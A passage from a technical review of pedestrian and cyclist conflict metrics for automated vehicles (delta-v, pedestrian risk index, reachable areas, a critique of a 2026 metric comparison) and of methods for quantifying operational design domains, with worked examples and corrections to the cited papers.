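*A Probabilistic Framework for Estimating the Risk of Pedestrian-Vehicle Conflicts at Intersections* (2022) argues that assuming constant speed tends to exaggerate the risk and misses drivers' evasive manoeuvres. The framework predicts paths with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. It uses a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to account for the different manoeuvres a driver might make. According to the paper, the framework gave steadier risk estimates than TTC and identified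 all the pedestrian-vehicle conflicts. This is perfect sensitivity, which does not measure how often the framework raised false alarms.

### Impact speed and the risk of death

The National Academies' *Pedestrian Safety Relative to Traffic-Speed Management* reviews studies of impact speed and finds that they all agree on the basic pattern: injuries get worse faster than speed rises. One of these studies, by Rosén and Sander in 2009, used German crash records to estimate a pedestrian's risk of death. With the impact speed $v$ in km/h, their curve is

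$$P(\text{death}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,6.9-0.09v}}.$$

| Impact speed | Risk of death |
|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.5% |
| 40 km/h | 3.6% |
| 50 km/h | 8.3% |
| 60 km/h | 18% |
| 70 km/h | 35% |
| 80 km/h | 57% |

Older figures are often much higher. Battistini, Lantieri and colleagues (2023), in *A Decision Support System for the safety evaluation of urban pedestrian crossings*, cite a 2008 source for a risk of 40% at 50 km/h and about 90% at 70 km/h or more. They also give 5% at 39 km/h, probably a misprint for 30. One reason for the higher figures is that older studies often used crash records with too many deaths and too few minor injuries, which raises the whole curve. The newer curve is more reliable, but it still averages over the people and cars in one set of crashes. An older person is more likely to die at a given speed than a younger one.

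A safety index that accounts for speed can still understate its effect. Battistini and colleagues rank crossings in Bologna by a risk score, which they multiply by 1 if cars travel below 30 km/h, by 1.5 from 30 to 50 km/h and by 2 above 50 km/h. Both sets of death risks increase far more than these multipliers between 30 and 70 km/h.

### Delta-v

*Delta-v* is the change in a road user's velocity during a collision. Crash investigators use it to estimate how severe the injuries are likely to be. If two road users with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and velocities $v_1$ and $v_2$ collide and then move on together, the delta-v of road user 1 is

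$$\Delta v_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,\lVert v_2 - v_1 \rVert.$$

Velocities have direction, so the angle of the collision affects delta-v. The pedestrian is much lighter than the car and so undergoes nearly all of the change in velocity. If the car from the example weighs 1,500 kg and hits the 75 kg pedestrian without braking, the pedestrian's delta-v is 13.3 m/s and the car's is 0.67 m/s.

Translating delta-v into a risk of death requires data on the right kind of road user. Westhofen's catalogue gives a formula that Joksch published in 1993 for collisions between two vehicles:

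$$P(\text{death}) \approx \left(\frac{\Delta v}{31.74\ \text{m/s}}\right)^4.$$

When two cars of equal mass collide at a closing speed of 13.9 m/s, each has a delta-v of 6.95 m/s, and Joksch's formula gives a risk of about 0.2%. For the pedestrian's delta-v of 13.3 m/s, it gives 3%, much less than the 8.3% in the table, because the formula describes people protected by a car.

The catalogue rates the validity of delta-v as high for collisions but very low for encounters without one. This makes sense, since any pedestrian a fast car passes would have had a high delta-v if hit. Delta-v needs to be combined with a measure of how close the encounter came to a collision.

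In 2017 Laureshyn and others proposed an *extended delta-v* for this purpose. It takes account of masses and directions of travel, and it also reduces the speeds by the amount the road users could still lose by braking before the collision. The catalogue describes a close relative, *conflict severity*, which assumes that one road user brakes hard from the start of the evasive manoeuvre. If we ignore the pedestrian's own walking speed, the corresponding value for the pedestrian is

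$$\Delta v_{\text{ped}} = \frac{m_{\text{car}}}{m_{\text{car}}+m_{\text{ped}}}\,(v - aT),$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $a$ its braking deceleration and $T$ the time to collision when it starts to brake. With one second left and braking at 6 m/s², the result is 7.5 m/s instead of about 13.

This is a cautious estimate. A braking car takes longer than one second to cover the remaining 13.9 metres, so it loses more speed than the formula assumes. It would hit the pedestrian at 5.1 m/s, giving the pedestrian a delta-v of 4.9 m/s. Calculating delta-v for the wrong road user is a more serious mistake. The catalogue's formula gives the delta-v of the road user who brakes, here the car, which is only 0.38 m/s.

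### The pedestrian risk index

In 2011, Cafiso and three co-authors proposed the *pedestrian risk index* for crossings. It combines how late the driver is with how fast the car would still be going when it reached the crossing. The calculation for one moment has four steps, where $d$ is the car's distance to the crossing and $t_r$ is the driver's reaction time.

1. Calculate the car's time to zebra, $\mathrm{TTZ} = d/v$. Here it is 25/13.9 = 1.80 seconds.
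2. Calculate the time the car needs to stop, $t_s = t_r + v/a$. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 6 m/s², it is 3.32 seconds.
3. Check that this is a conflict. The pedestrian must be due at the conflict area before the car, and the car must be due before it could have stopped. The three times are 1.43, 1.80 and 3.32 seconds, so both conditions hold.
4. Calculate the speed at which the car would reach the crossing if the driver reacted now:

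$$s_{\text{imp}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a(d - v t_r)} = \sqrt{193.2 - 12 \times 11.1} \approx 7.7\ \text{m/s}.$$

The index adds up the squared impact speed, multiplied by the missing time, over the whole conflict:

$$\mathrm{PRI} = \int s_{\text{imp}}^2\,(t_s - \mathrm{TTZ})\,dt.$$

At this moment, the expression inside the integral is 60.0 × 1.52, or about 91. If the driver does nothing for another half second, the impact speed rises to 12.0 m/s and the expression to about 289. That half second adds about 92 to the index.

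The square of the impact speed only roughly approximates injury risk. When speed is squared, an impact at 13.9 m/s counts 3.2 times as much as one at 7.7 m/s, but the risk of death on Rosén and Sander's curve is almost seven times as high.

Anyone who programs the index has to correct the impact speed in some situations. Between 30 and 46 metres from the crossing, the car in the example meets the time condition for a conflict although the driver could still stop, because the condition compares the stopping time with the arrival time of a car that doesn't brake. The number under the square root in the impact speed formula is then negative, and the impact speed should be zero. At less than 13.9 metres, the car reaches the crossing before the driver has reacted, and the formula gives an impact speed above the car's current speed of 13.9 m/s, for example 15.5 m/s at 10 metres. The impact speed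 should then equal the current speed.

Another problem is that Westhofen's catalogue gives the unit as m²/s³, which doesn't fit its own formula. A squared speed multiplied by a time is in m²/s, and integrating that over time gives m².

*In-vehicle stereo vision system for identification of traffic conflicts* (Cafiso, Di Graziano and Pappalardo, 2017), a later paper by the index's first author, uses a different version of the index. The researchers fitted a city bus in Catania, Italy, with a stereo camera to measure its distance to pedestrians. They add up the values at successive instants without multiplying by the time between them, so the unit is m²/s, and a camera that takes 30 readings per second gives a total about three times as high as one that takes 10. They also square the vehicle's current speed instead of its impact speed. In the example, this increases the result from 91 to 293.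 Using their values for a bus driver (a reaction time of 2 seconds and gentler braking at 5.4 m/s²) increases it to 536.

The versions also differ on what counts as a conflict. The bus version requires the pedestrian to be in the vehicle's path when the vehicle arrives. If the pedestrian in the example were half a metre from the car's path, they would have left it after 1.64 seconds, before the car arrived. The catalogue's condition would still count this as a conflict because the pedestrian reaches the path first.

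These differences matter for the published values, which Westhofen's catalogue takes from the 2011 paper:

| Crossing design | Pedestrian risk index |
|---|---|
| Faded markings | 1,992 |
| Visible markings | 1,623 |
| Visible markings and a speed bump | 407 |
| Raised visible markings and a speed bump | 161 |

These numbers describe four designs and don't mark a boundary between safe and dangerous, although the catalogue lists them as target values. They may be in m² or m²/s, depending on whether the original calculation summed or integrated, so comparing them with a new measurement is risky. Comparing them with one another is more reasonable. The index is about 75% lower with a speed bump than with visible markings alone.

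Part of that difference is built into the formula, which gives slower traffic a lower index. At 30 km/h, a car 25 metres away could stop in about 14 metres, so its impact speed would be zero and that moment would add nothing to the index. Testing whether the index predicts injuries would require injury records, and the catalogue lists no empirical analysis of the index.

### Personal space and reachable areas

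The *space occupancy index* needs neither a crossing nor a predicted collision. The analyst draws a personal space around each road user and counts how often other people's spaces overlap with it. If $C(t)$ is the number of road users whose space overlaps with a given person's at time $t$, then

$$\mathrm{SOI} = \sum_{t=t_0}^{t_e} C(t).$$

Researchers introduced the index for pedestrians and cyclists, who often share paths without lanes. Suppose two cyclists pass a pedestrian, and their spaces overlap with the pedestrian's for 0.6 and 0.4 seconds. The index is 10 at 10 readings per second, but 25 at 25 readings per second for the same encounter. Dividing by the number of readings makes the result independent of the reading rate. Over a 20-second recording, both rates give 0.05, the average number of people in the pedestrian's space.

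The index treats every overlap alike, so a fast cyclist who crosses the edge of the space for a tenth of a second counts less than a friend who walks alongside for a minute. Westhofen and colleagues rate its validity as only medium because it ignores speed and timing, and they found no target values for it in their review.

*Reachable-area methods* bring time back in. Instead of predicting one path, they calculate every place that a road user could reach within a given time. If a pedestrian can turn in any direction at once, the area is a circle with radius

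$$r = v_{\text{ped}}\,t.$$

An encounter is critical if the area the pedestrian or cyclist could reach overlaps with the vehicle's path or with the area the vehicle could reach. For example, if a pedestrian walks along the pavement at 1.4 m/s, parallel to a car's path and 3 metres away from it, a constant-velocity model predicts no collision. But the area the pedestrian could reach touches the car's path after 2.1 seconds, or after 1.1 seconds if the analyst assumes that the pedestrian might speed up to 2.8 m/s.

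This flags the pedestrian who suddenly turns, but also many people who never leave the pavement. Doubling the time horizon quadruples the circle's area, so with a long enough horizon, everybody on a busy street counts as critical.

One remedy is to calculate how likely the road user is to be in each part of the area. Westhofen's catalogue describes a method for this that Althoff and colleagues published in 2009. It divides positions and speeds into cells and estimates the probability of moving from one cell to another in a short time step. For a given control input, such as braking, that probability is the share of the reachable region that lies in the new cell. Repeating the calculation over successive time steps gives a probability for each later position. To get the collision probability, the method multiplies the two road users' probabilities for every pair of positions in which their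 bodies would overlap, then adds up the products.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the two road users move independently, but at a crossing they usually react to each other. The driver slows because the pedestrian looks determined to cross, or the pedestrian waits because the car isn't slowing. A method that ignores such reactions tends to overestimate the danger of encounters that the two resolve by adjusting to each other. The catalogue rates the method's validity as high, depending on the models, but mentions no representative empirical test.

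### A comparison on simulated pedestrians

*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) compares six existing metrics with a new one for pedestrians. Its purpose is to evaluate object detection, so "critical" here means that the vehicle has to perceive the object to avoid a dangerous situation. A pedestrian can be critical in this sense even if a collision is unlikely.

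Gamerdinger and colleagues used DeepAccident, a simulated dataset whose crash scenarios follow American crash reports. They chose simulated data because real crash datasets usually lack the sizes and speeds of the road users. Four vehicles in each scenario carry sensors, and the researchers looked at 480 scenarios from all four, which gave 1,920 scenarios with 161,744 frames and about 5.46 million labelled objects.

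No standard defines which objects are critical, so the researchers made two sets of labels. The first set labels an object critical if three existing metrics all flag it: TTC with a threshold of 3 seconds, a crash index that also includes severity, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for safe distances. The second set is based on comparing the sensor vehicle's known trajectory with the area each object could reach. For pedestrians, this area is roughly a circle with the radius given above.

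The new metric, CVRU, also uses reachable areas. The pedestrian's area is a near-circle, shifted slightly forwards because people seldom turn back, and is based on an assumed speed of 2.8 m/s. A pedestrian is critical if this area overlaps with the vehicle's possible positions, or if they are on the road ahead within twice the braking distance, with a minimum zone of 6 metres for a stationary vehicle. The paper's explanation of its overlap formula reverses the two outcomes, which a reimplementation should correct.

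The table gives the results for pedestrians. *Precision* is the share of a metric's alarms that match a critical label, *recall* is another name for sensitivity, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Metric | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Modified TTC | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Time to accident | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| Crash index function | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
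| RSS | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| SACRED, a set of motorway distance metrics | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| CVRU, the new metric | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Almost every pedestrian that TTC flags has a critical label, but it flags only about 3 of every 100 pedestrians with that label. Time to accident finds nearly all of them because it flags nearly every pedestrian. Its precision therefore suggests that about 9% of the pedestrians have a critical label. If so, a rule that flagged every pedestrian would have an F1 of about 0.17, at least as good as every older metric except RSS.

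CVRU does much better than RSS, although it still misses 55% of the pedestrians labelled critical. Its printed F1 of 0.57 does not match the printed precision and recall, which give 0.61. The improvement in F1 over RSS is 47% with the printed value and 58% with the recalculated one.

### Labels that resemble the metric

Gamerdinger and colleagues don't say which set of labels they used for these results, but the table rules out the set based on three metrics. In that set, an object is critical only if TTC, the crash index and RSS all flag it, so each metric would have a recall of 1, but their recalls are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.28. The labels almost certainly come from the reachable areas, at least in large part.

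This largely explains the results for TTC. If a constant-velocity model predicts that a pedestrian will collide with the vehicle within the time horizon, the collision point lies inside the pedestrian's reachable circle. Nearly every TTC alarm therefore matches a critical label, as long as the vehicle moves roughly as predicted. But the circle also includes all the other directions in which the pedestrian could walk, which TTC ignores. From the definitions alone, one would expect TTC to have high precision and very low recall.

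CVRU has an advantage in this comparison because it and the labels both treat a pedestrian as critical when a roughly circular reachable area overlaps with where the vehicle will or could be. The two definitions differ, since the labels use the pedestrian's own speed and the vehicle's known future path, and CVRU's recall of 0.45 shows that these differences matter. But the comparison mostly measures how well each metric reproduces a cautious definition of "critical". If the labels had marked only the pedestrians who stepped in front of the vehicle, CVRU might have had many more false alarms and TTC a higher recall.

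A fairer test would use labels that neither method helped to create. Trained observers could grade recorded encounters without seeing the metrics, or researchers could check what each pedestrian did over the next few seconds.

In the same paper, Gamerdinger and colleagues train statistical models to predict the labels for all types of road user from an object's class, position, size, direction, relative velocity and visibility. The best, a random forest, has a precision of 0.93, a recall of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.94 (the abstract gives 0.96). This shows that software can learn the labelling rule, which is useful if the original rule needs knowledge of the future, but not that the rule is right. The score is probably a little too high, because they chose the decision threshold that worked best on the test data. They also don't mention keeping all the frames of one scenario together when they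 split the data into training and test sets. If they let frames from one scenario fall into both sets, the model was tested on pedestrians who also appeared in its training data a fraction of a second earlier.

Simulation suits some of this work because every position and speed is known exactly, so camera error can't cause errors in a metric, and because researchers can replay the same scene with one detail changed. It is little help in estimating how often real pedestrians hesitate, run or turn back, because simulated pedestrians move as programmed. In DeepAccident, the scripted crashes are between the sensor vehicles, while the pedestrians and cyclists are background traffic. The results for pedestrians therefore rest on what might have happened to people outside the scripted crashes.

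### Cyclists

Research often groups cyclists with pedestrians, as in *Evaluating the reliability of automatically generated pedestrian and bicycle crash surrogates* (2023). For motion models, however, a cyclist is in some ways more like a car than like a pedestrian. A bicycle can't move sideways or turn on the spot, and at 5 m/s it takes several metres to stop.

Gamerdinger and colleagues take this into account in their labels. They represent where a pedestrian could go as a circle, and where a cyclist could go as a wedge that opens 22.5 degrees to each side of the direction of travel. In 2 seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s could be up to 2.8 metres away in any direction. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s could be up to 10 metres ahead and up to 3.8 metres to one side, but not behind. The labels use the same angle for bicycles and motorcycles at every speed, which is crude because a fast rider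 can't turn as sharply as a slow one. The paper gives no separate results for cyclists, so we can't tell from the CVRU figures how well it would work for them.

Suppose a taxi is travelling beside a cyclist and is about to turn right across the cyclist's path. A constant-velocity model predicts no collision while the two travel side by side. Their reachable areas overlap well before the taxi starts to turn, so a method based on reachable areas gives a warning in time. It would also give a warning whenever a car overtakes a cyclist in the next lane.

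Collision severity also depends more on direction for a cyclist than for a pedestrian, because the cyclist is moving faster. For example, a 1,500 kg car travelling at 8 m/s might hit a cyclist riding at 5 m/s, where the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The cyclist's delta-v is 8.9 m/s if the car hits at a right angle and 2.8 m/s if it hits from behind. But delta-v describes only the first impact, and a cyclist who falls under the wheels of a slowly turning lorry can die even if that impact's delta-v is very low.

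## How is an operational design domain turned into numbers?

A time to collision describes one encounter. It does not show whether the developer has tested the vehicle in fog, or how often fog occurs where the vehicle will drive. Both questions concern the operational design domain (ODD). To answer them in numbers, an engineer needs the ODD as a list of attributes and permitted values.

### Writing the conditions down

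ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually cited by its number, ISO 34503, is the international standard for such lists. It sorts attributes under three headings: scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). For a driverless taxi on streets with limits up to 50 km/h, a short version might look like this:

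| ISO heading | Attribute | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road | Residential street, main street, one-way street, street with tram tracks |
| Scenery | Junction | None, traffic lights, priority signs, roundabout |
| Environment | Weather | Dry, light rain, heavy rain, fog |
| Environment | Light | Daylight, twilight, lit night, unlit night |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic | Empty, light, dense, queuing |

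Attributes can depend on one another. In ISO's example, a vehicle may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only at 40 km/h in rain. A broad entry includes everything beneath it. A developer who permits "rainfall" permits rain of any intensity, so if the vehicle can handle only light rain, the developer has to add the limit of 2.5 mm per hour. BSI (2025), the British standards body, has turned its earlier list of attributes, PAS 1883, into a guide to applying the ISO standard.

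The industry association ASAM (2025) released OpenODD 1.0.0, which defines how to store an ODD as rules that include or exclude conditions, for example in tables or in YAML, a plain-text format. Software can then check whether the current situation lies inside the ODD.

*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) automates this check with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. In its example, a parking assistant accepts spaces longer than 12 metres on a curve, unless the surface has puddles or snow *and* the space is on the hard shoulder or juts into the vehicle's lane. The solver correctly rejects a 13-metre space on a snowy shoulder. But because of the "and", it would accept a snowy space that is off the shoulder and clear of the lane, which the developer may not have intended. If the sensors don't report the surface, the solver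 can also assume it is dry and wrongly accept the space on the shoulder.

A list can also leave conditions out. An earlier concept paper by ASAM explains that no list of attributes is ever exhaustive, so completeness only has a meaning relative to a chosen taxonomy. Kaiser, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the definition of metrics for the assessment of operational design domains*, turn this into a formula. If $O$ is the set of all combinations in the taxonomy, $P$ the set that the developer explicitly permits and $F$ the set that the developer explicitly forbids, then

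$$\text{completeness} = \frac{|P \cup F|}{|O|}.$$

Suppose the taxonomy has six kinds of weather, the four in the table plus snow and hail. If the taxi's developer forbids snow but forgets hail, and the other attributes are complete, completeness is 5/6, or 83%. Whether the taxi may drive in hail then depends on a default rule, which either forbids everything unmentioned (restrictive) or allows it (permissive).

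### Reaching 100% with 4, 16 or 1,024 tests

The taxi's five attributes have four values each, which gives $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations, but four tests are enough to include every value once. The first test uses the first value in every row of the table, the second test uses the second value, and so on.

In those four tests, fog appears only at a roundabout on a two-way street with tram tracks, on an unlit night in queuing traffic. To cover every *pair* of values, such as fog with daylight, the developer needs 16 tests. Two of the five attributes can be chosen in 10 ways, each with 16 pairs of values, which makes 160 pairs. Each test covers 10 of them, so at least 16 tests are needed, and a plan called an orthogonal array reaches that minimum. A similar plan with 64 tests covers every combination of three values.

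| Tests | Single values | Pairs | Groups of three | Full combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 25% | 6.25% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6.25% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A developer could truthfully report any of these as 100% coverage, so the figure means little unless the developer also states what was counted. If the taxi fails only at roundabouts in heavy rain on unlit nights, the 16 tests have a one in four chance of including that combination, assuming the failure is equally likely to occur in any combination of three values.

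The 1,024 tests don't cover changes between conditions. Kaiser and colleagues point out that such changes often provoke safety-critical reactions, so a drive in sunshine and another in rain don't replace a drive during which it starts to rain. In the taxi's ODD, each combination can change into 15 others that differ in a single attribute, which gives 15,360 possible changes. An ODD also contains little about behaviour, so all 1,024 tests could take place without a cyclist riding beside the taxi as it turns right.

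*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes classification trees, which carmakers widely use to choose tests systematically, but argues that an ODD is complex enough to need more general structures.

### Coverage by tags, parameters and catalogues

*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review from a European research project, sorts published coverage metrics by whether they meet two requirements that Alexander and colleagues proposed. A metric should be a percentage, and 100% should be achievable in practice. Kilometres driven don't meet the first requirement because there is no total distance to divide by.

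*Tag coverage* meets both. Analysts label each scenario with tags for its conditions, and in the simplest version

$$C_{\text{tag}} = \frac{\text{required tags that occur in at least one scenario}}{\text{all required tags}}.$$

If 18 of the 20 values in the taxi's operational design domain occur in the data, coverage is 90%. One foggy scenario counts as much as 10,000 in daylight, so requiring a minimum number of scenarios per tag makes the result more informative.

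*Parameter coverage* concerns quantities such as speed and distance. A test at exactly 5 m/s covers a single point on a continuous scale, so the analyst has to divide the scale into intervals or count each test as covering nearby values too. Suppose cyclists ride at 2 to 8 m/s, and this range is divided into six intervals of 1 m/s, with one test in the middle of each. Coverage is 100%, but with intervals of 0.5 m/s the same tests cover only 50%. If the taxi's speed is also divided into six intervals, there are 36 combinations, and six tests can cover at most 17% of them. One method in the review checks each parameter separately and would still give 100%. Another method uses "parameter coverage" for the settings of the driving software that affect a test's result.

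A third approach starts from a catalogue of predefined scenarios, such as "the taxi turns right across a cyclist's path". The analyst calculates how thoroughly the tests cover each scenario's parameters, then combines the results into one figure for the ODD. This assumes that the catalogue covers the whole ODD. If it omits cyclists riding on the wrong side of the road, coverage can reach 100% without a test of that case.

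Analysts can check the catalogue against recorded traffic. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) explains that de Gelder and colleagues distinguish between how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover and how much of the recorded driving the catalogue covers. If scenarios from the catalogue describe 54 minutes of an hour's drive, the second figure is 90%. But a minute can count as covered because the taxi is following a van, even if no scenario describes the cyclist on the wrong side. The review therefore also lists one metric that counts the relevant road users covered and another that measures whether they are covered when they matter. Analysts can also build a catalogue by grouping similar recorded trajectories, which *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers a good starting point.

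Some scores mix coverage with other qualities. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates tools that generate test scenarios with an "ODD Coverage Score". It gives each tool a mark $a_k$ between 0.1 and 1 on six dimensions and averages them:

$$\mathrm{OCS} = 100 \times \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} a_k.$$

The dimensions are road types, vulnerable road users, the complexity of the road layout, the complexity of interactions, how well users can control the scenarios, and the variety of traffic rules. Weather and light have no dimension of their own. A tool with the lowest mark for vulnerable road users and full marks for everything else scores 85 out of 100. The score is for comparing tools and doesn't measure how much of a particular vehicle's ODD has been tested.

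### Estimating what nobody has recorded yet

Without a catalogue, analysts can watch how quickly new data stop adding anything new. Glasmacher and colleagues, whose method the review describes, represent each recorded scenario as an ellipsoid in the space of its parameters. The volume of all the ellipsoids together, without counting overlaps twice, is the space covered so far. It grows quickly at first and then more slowly, and the method fits a Weibull curve to that growth:

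$$V(n) = V_\infty\left(1-e^{-(n/\lambda)^k}\right), \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{V(n)}{V_\infty}.$$

Here $V(n)$ is the volume after $n$ scenarios, $V_\infty$ is the estimated final volume, and $\lambda$ and $k$ determine how quickly the curve flattens and what shape it takes. Coverage approaches 100% but never reaches it.

The weakness is the estimate of the final volume. Suppose the ellipsoids fill 50 units of volume after 1,000 scenarios and 75 after 2,000. With $k = 1$, the curve through these two points levels off at 100 units, so coverage is 75%. With $k = 0.7$, it levels off at about 210 units, so coverage is only 36%. More measurements help to choose between the curves, but the two differ by only 3 units after 500 scenarios (29 and 32) and mostly diverge beyond 2,000, where there are no measurements.

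Other measures of saturation don't require an estimate of the total. One uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the distribution of the data before and after new recordings are added. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Another checks whether the number of different manoeuvre sequences has levelled off. According to the review, neither measure is a percentage, which makes it hard to decide how much data is enough. A curve may also flatten only because the test cars keep driving the same streets in the same season.

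### How often a situation occurs

Exposure requires two numbers, because a type of situation can have a frequency but an exact situation cannot. In 200 hours of recorded driving, a taxi might turn right beside a cyclist 40 times, which gives

$$\lambda = \frac{40}{200\ \text{h}} = 0.2 \text{ encounters per hour}.$$

The probability that the cyclist is riding at exactly 5 m/s is zero because speed is continuous. Analysts therefore estimate a probability density and use it to calculate the probability of a range of speeds. If cyclists ride faster than 8 m/s in 5% of the encounters, the taxi can expect such an encounter 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 times per hour, or once every 100 hours.

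Both numbers are uncertain. If the encounters occur independently, the standard error of a count of 40 is about $\sqrt{40}$, so the rate has a standard error of about 16%. The 5% is based on only two cyclists. The review finds that authors seldom discuss this uncertainty for scenario exposure, although standard statistical methods can estimate it, such as recalculating the density from many random resamples of the data.

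Another source of error is combining attributes as if they were independent. Kaiser and colleagues give the example of a country where 30% of driving is on motorways and 20% is at night. Multiplying the two gives 6% on motorways at night, but the true figure could be 3% if people avoid motorways after dark. The correct calculation requires the joint distribution, but the data needed to estimate it grows quickly with the number of parameters, so analysts often assume independence anyway.

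A coarse scale of exposure can be enough for hazard analysis. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses classes from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (situations that occur on almost every drive), and adjacent classes differ by a factor of about ten. Exposure can also define which situations a vehicle has to handle. Nakamura and colleagues treated the central 99% of a parameter's distribution as "reasonably foreseeable", a term from UN rules on automated driving. If an analyst does this separately for three independent parameters, only about 97% of encounters have all three values in range.

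Exposure can also be used to weight coverage. If 100 of the taxi's 1,024 combinations account for 95% of its driving time, testing only those gives a weighted coverage of 95% and an unweighted coverage of about 10%. The weighted figure describes ordinary driving better, but tests in rare conditions barely raise it, even if those conditions are much more dangerous.

### Size and fit

Kaiser and colleagues calculate the size of an ODD by counting or weighting its values. A vehicle that can use motorways and country roads but not city streets covers two of three road types, or 67%. If motorways make up 25% of a region's road kilometres and country roads 40%, the vehicle covers 65% of the network. For a continuous attribute, they compare the lengths of the ranges. An ODD with lane widths from 2.5 to 4 metres covers 75% of a taxonomy's range of 2 to 4 metres.

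To combine attributes, they suggest a weighted sum. In their example, a vehicle can handle 75% of roads by lane width and 50% by road type, and the customer gives these weights of 0.8 and 0.2:

$$0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.7.$$

The result is a customer rating, not the share of the road network that the vehicle can use. A road must meet both conditions to be usable, so that share is at most 50% and possibly as low as 25%.

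For the fit between two ODDs, $A$ and $B$, Kaiser and colleagues borrow the Jaccard index from image recognition:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The index is 1 for identical ODDs and 0 for ODDs that share no combinations. Suppose a rival taxi has the same ODD as the one above, except that it can drive in snow but not in fog. Both ODDs are the same size, with 1,024 combinations each. They share 768, and together they include 1,280, so the index is 0.6. In a town with frequent fog, the rival's inability to drive in fog would matter more than the size of its ODD or the index.

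The paper defines an ODD as a set of combinations. A motorway-only system and a city-only system share no combinations, so their overlap index is 0 even if they accept the same lane widths. The paper mistakenly gives the overlap in this example as above zero, which is true for lane width alone and could mislead a programmer.

A planned journey provides a more practical test of fit. Kaiser and colleagues used OpenStreetMap to analyse a drive from Aachen via Berlin to a town south of Munich. For a system that works on every motorway, 98% of the distance and 93% of the time lie inside the ODD. They then removed the places where a lane ends, because an early version of the system might not be able to merge:

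| | All motorway | Without lane ends |
|---|---|---|
| Distance inside the ODD | 1,206 km | 1,117 km |
| Time inside the ODD | 10.8 h | 10.0 h |
| Longest stretch without a takeover | 5.7 h | about 10 min |
| Takeovers by the driver | 2 | 258 |

The distance drops by only 7%, but the driver now has to take over about once every 4 kilometres. The 7% is probably an underestimate. The paper suggests treating the last kilometre before a lane end and the 200 metres after it as outside the ODD. For 258 lane ends, that could remove up to 310 km instead of 89, leaving only about three quarters of the motorway distance.

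If the system also can't drive where there is no speed limit, the result changes even more, and about 306 km remain. A reduced mode that stays out of the left-most lane could cover these gaps, but travel would be slower.

### Leaving the ODD

Unlike those takeovers, other exits from the ODD cannot be predicted from a map. In April 2024, *Operational Design Domains in Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) listed the limits of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot. The system worked only on German motorways in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h, with at least two lanes, visible markings and no tunnels. It had to hand back control in heavy rain, for example. Such a system also reaches the edge of its ODD when a traffic jam clears, even though nothing has gone wrong.

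*Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)* (2020) therefore recommends tracking how often events such as unexpected snow force the vehicle out of its ODD. A rate per 1,000 km is a simple way to compare fleets, provided planned handovers are counted separately. Exits the vehicle doesn't detect also need a separate count, which requires an independent record of conditions, such as weather data.

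The number of ODD exits depends on how the developer defines the limit. ISO allows limits with a time element, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. If a vehicle meets five 30-second cloudbursts in an hour, it leaves the ODD five times under a plain ban on heavy rain, but not at all if the two-minute limit applies to each burst separately.

The time spent near a limit can reveal a problem before any exit occurs. Let $m(t)$ be the remaining margin at time $t$, and $\delta$ the margin below which the analyst calls the vehicle "near" the limit. Over a drive of length $T$, the share of time near the limit is

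$$B = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \mathbf{1}[\,m(t) < \delta\,]\,dt,$$

where the bracket counts as 1 when the condition holds and as 0 otherwise. If a taxi may drive in up to 2.5 mm of rain per hour, and it rains at between 2 and 2.5 mm per hour for 12 minutes of a one-hour drive, then $B$ is 20% for a margin of 0.5 mm per hour. The choice of margin is open. ISO wants the vehicle to foresee the boundary with enough time to react, but its standard doesn't cover monitoring requirements in detail.

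Exits also affect what a developer has to test. ISO calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, where the system should, for instance, refuse to switch on. *Automated Vehicle Traffic* adds that a vehicle without a driver on standby must be able to bring itself to safety after leaving its ODD. That manoeuvre in effect needs a second ODD that covers almost any conditions the vehicle could meet.

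### Estimating a safe region from driving data

All the measures so far start from limits that a developer has written down. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle*, instead use recorded driving to estimate in which situations a vehicle is safe and how reliably it stays in them. For a car following another, they describe each recorded moment by the two speeds and the gap, which makes it a point in three-dimensional space. With several surrounding vehicles and pedestrians, the space has up to 17 dimensions.

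The method has three steps.

1. Remove all the points that belong to recorded collisions, or that the data connect to them.
2. Draw a region around the remaining points, using an *alpha shape*. This works like shrink-wrap, and the parameter $\alpha$ sets how tightly it fits.
3. Replay the recorded steps from one moment to the next in random order, and count how many in a row, $N$, start and end inside the region.

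The bound comes from the same reasoning as the $3/r$ rule for miles without a death. With $\epsilon$ as the share of steps that leave the region, setting $(1-\epsilon)^N$ equal to a small number $\beta$ gives

$$\epsilon \le 1 - e^{\ln\beta/N}.$$

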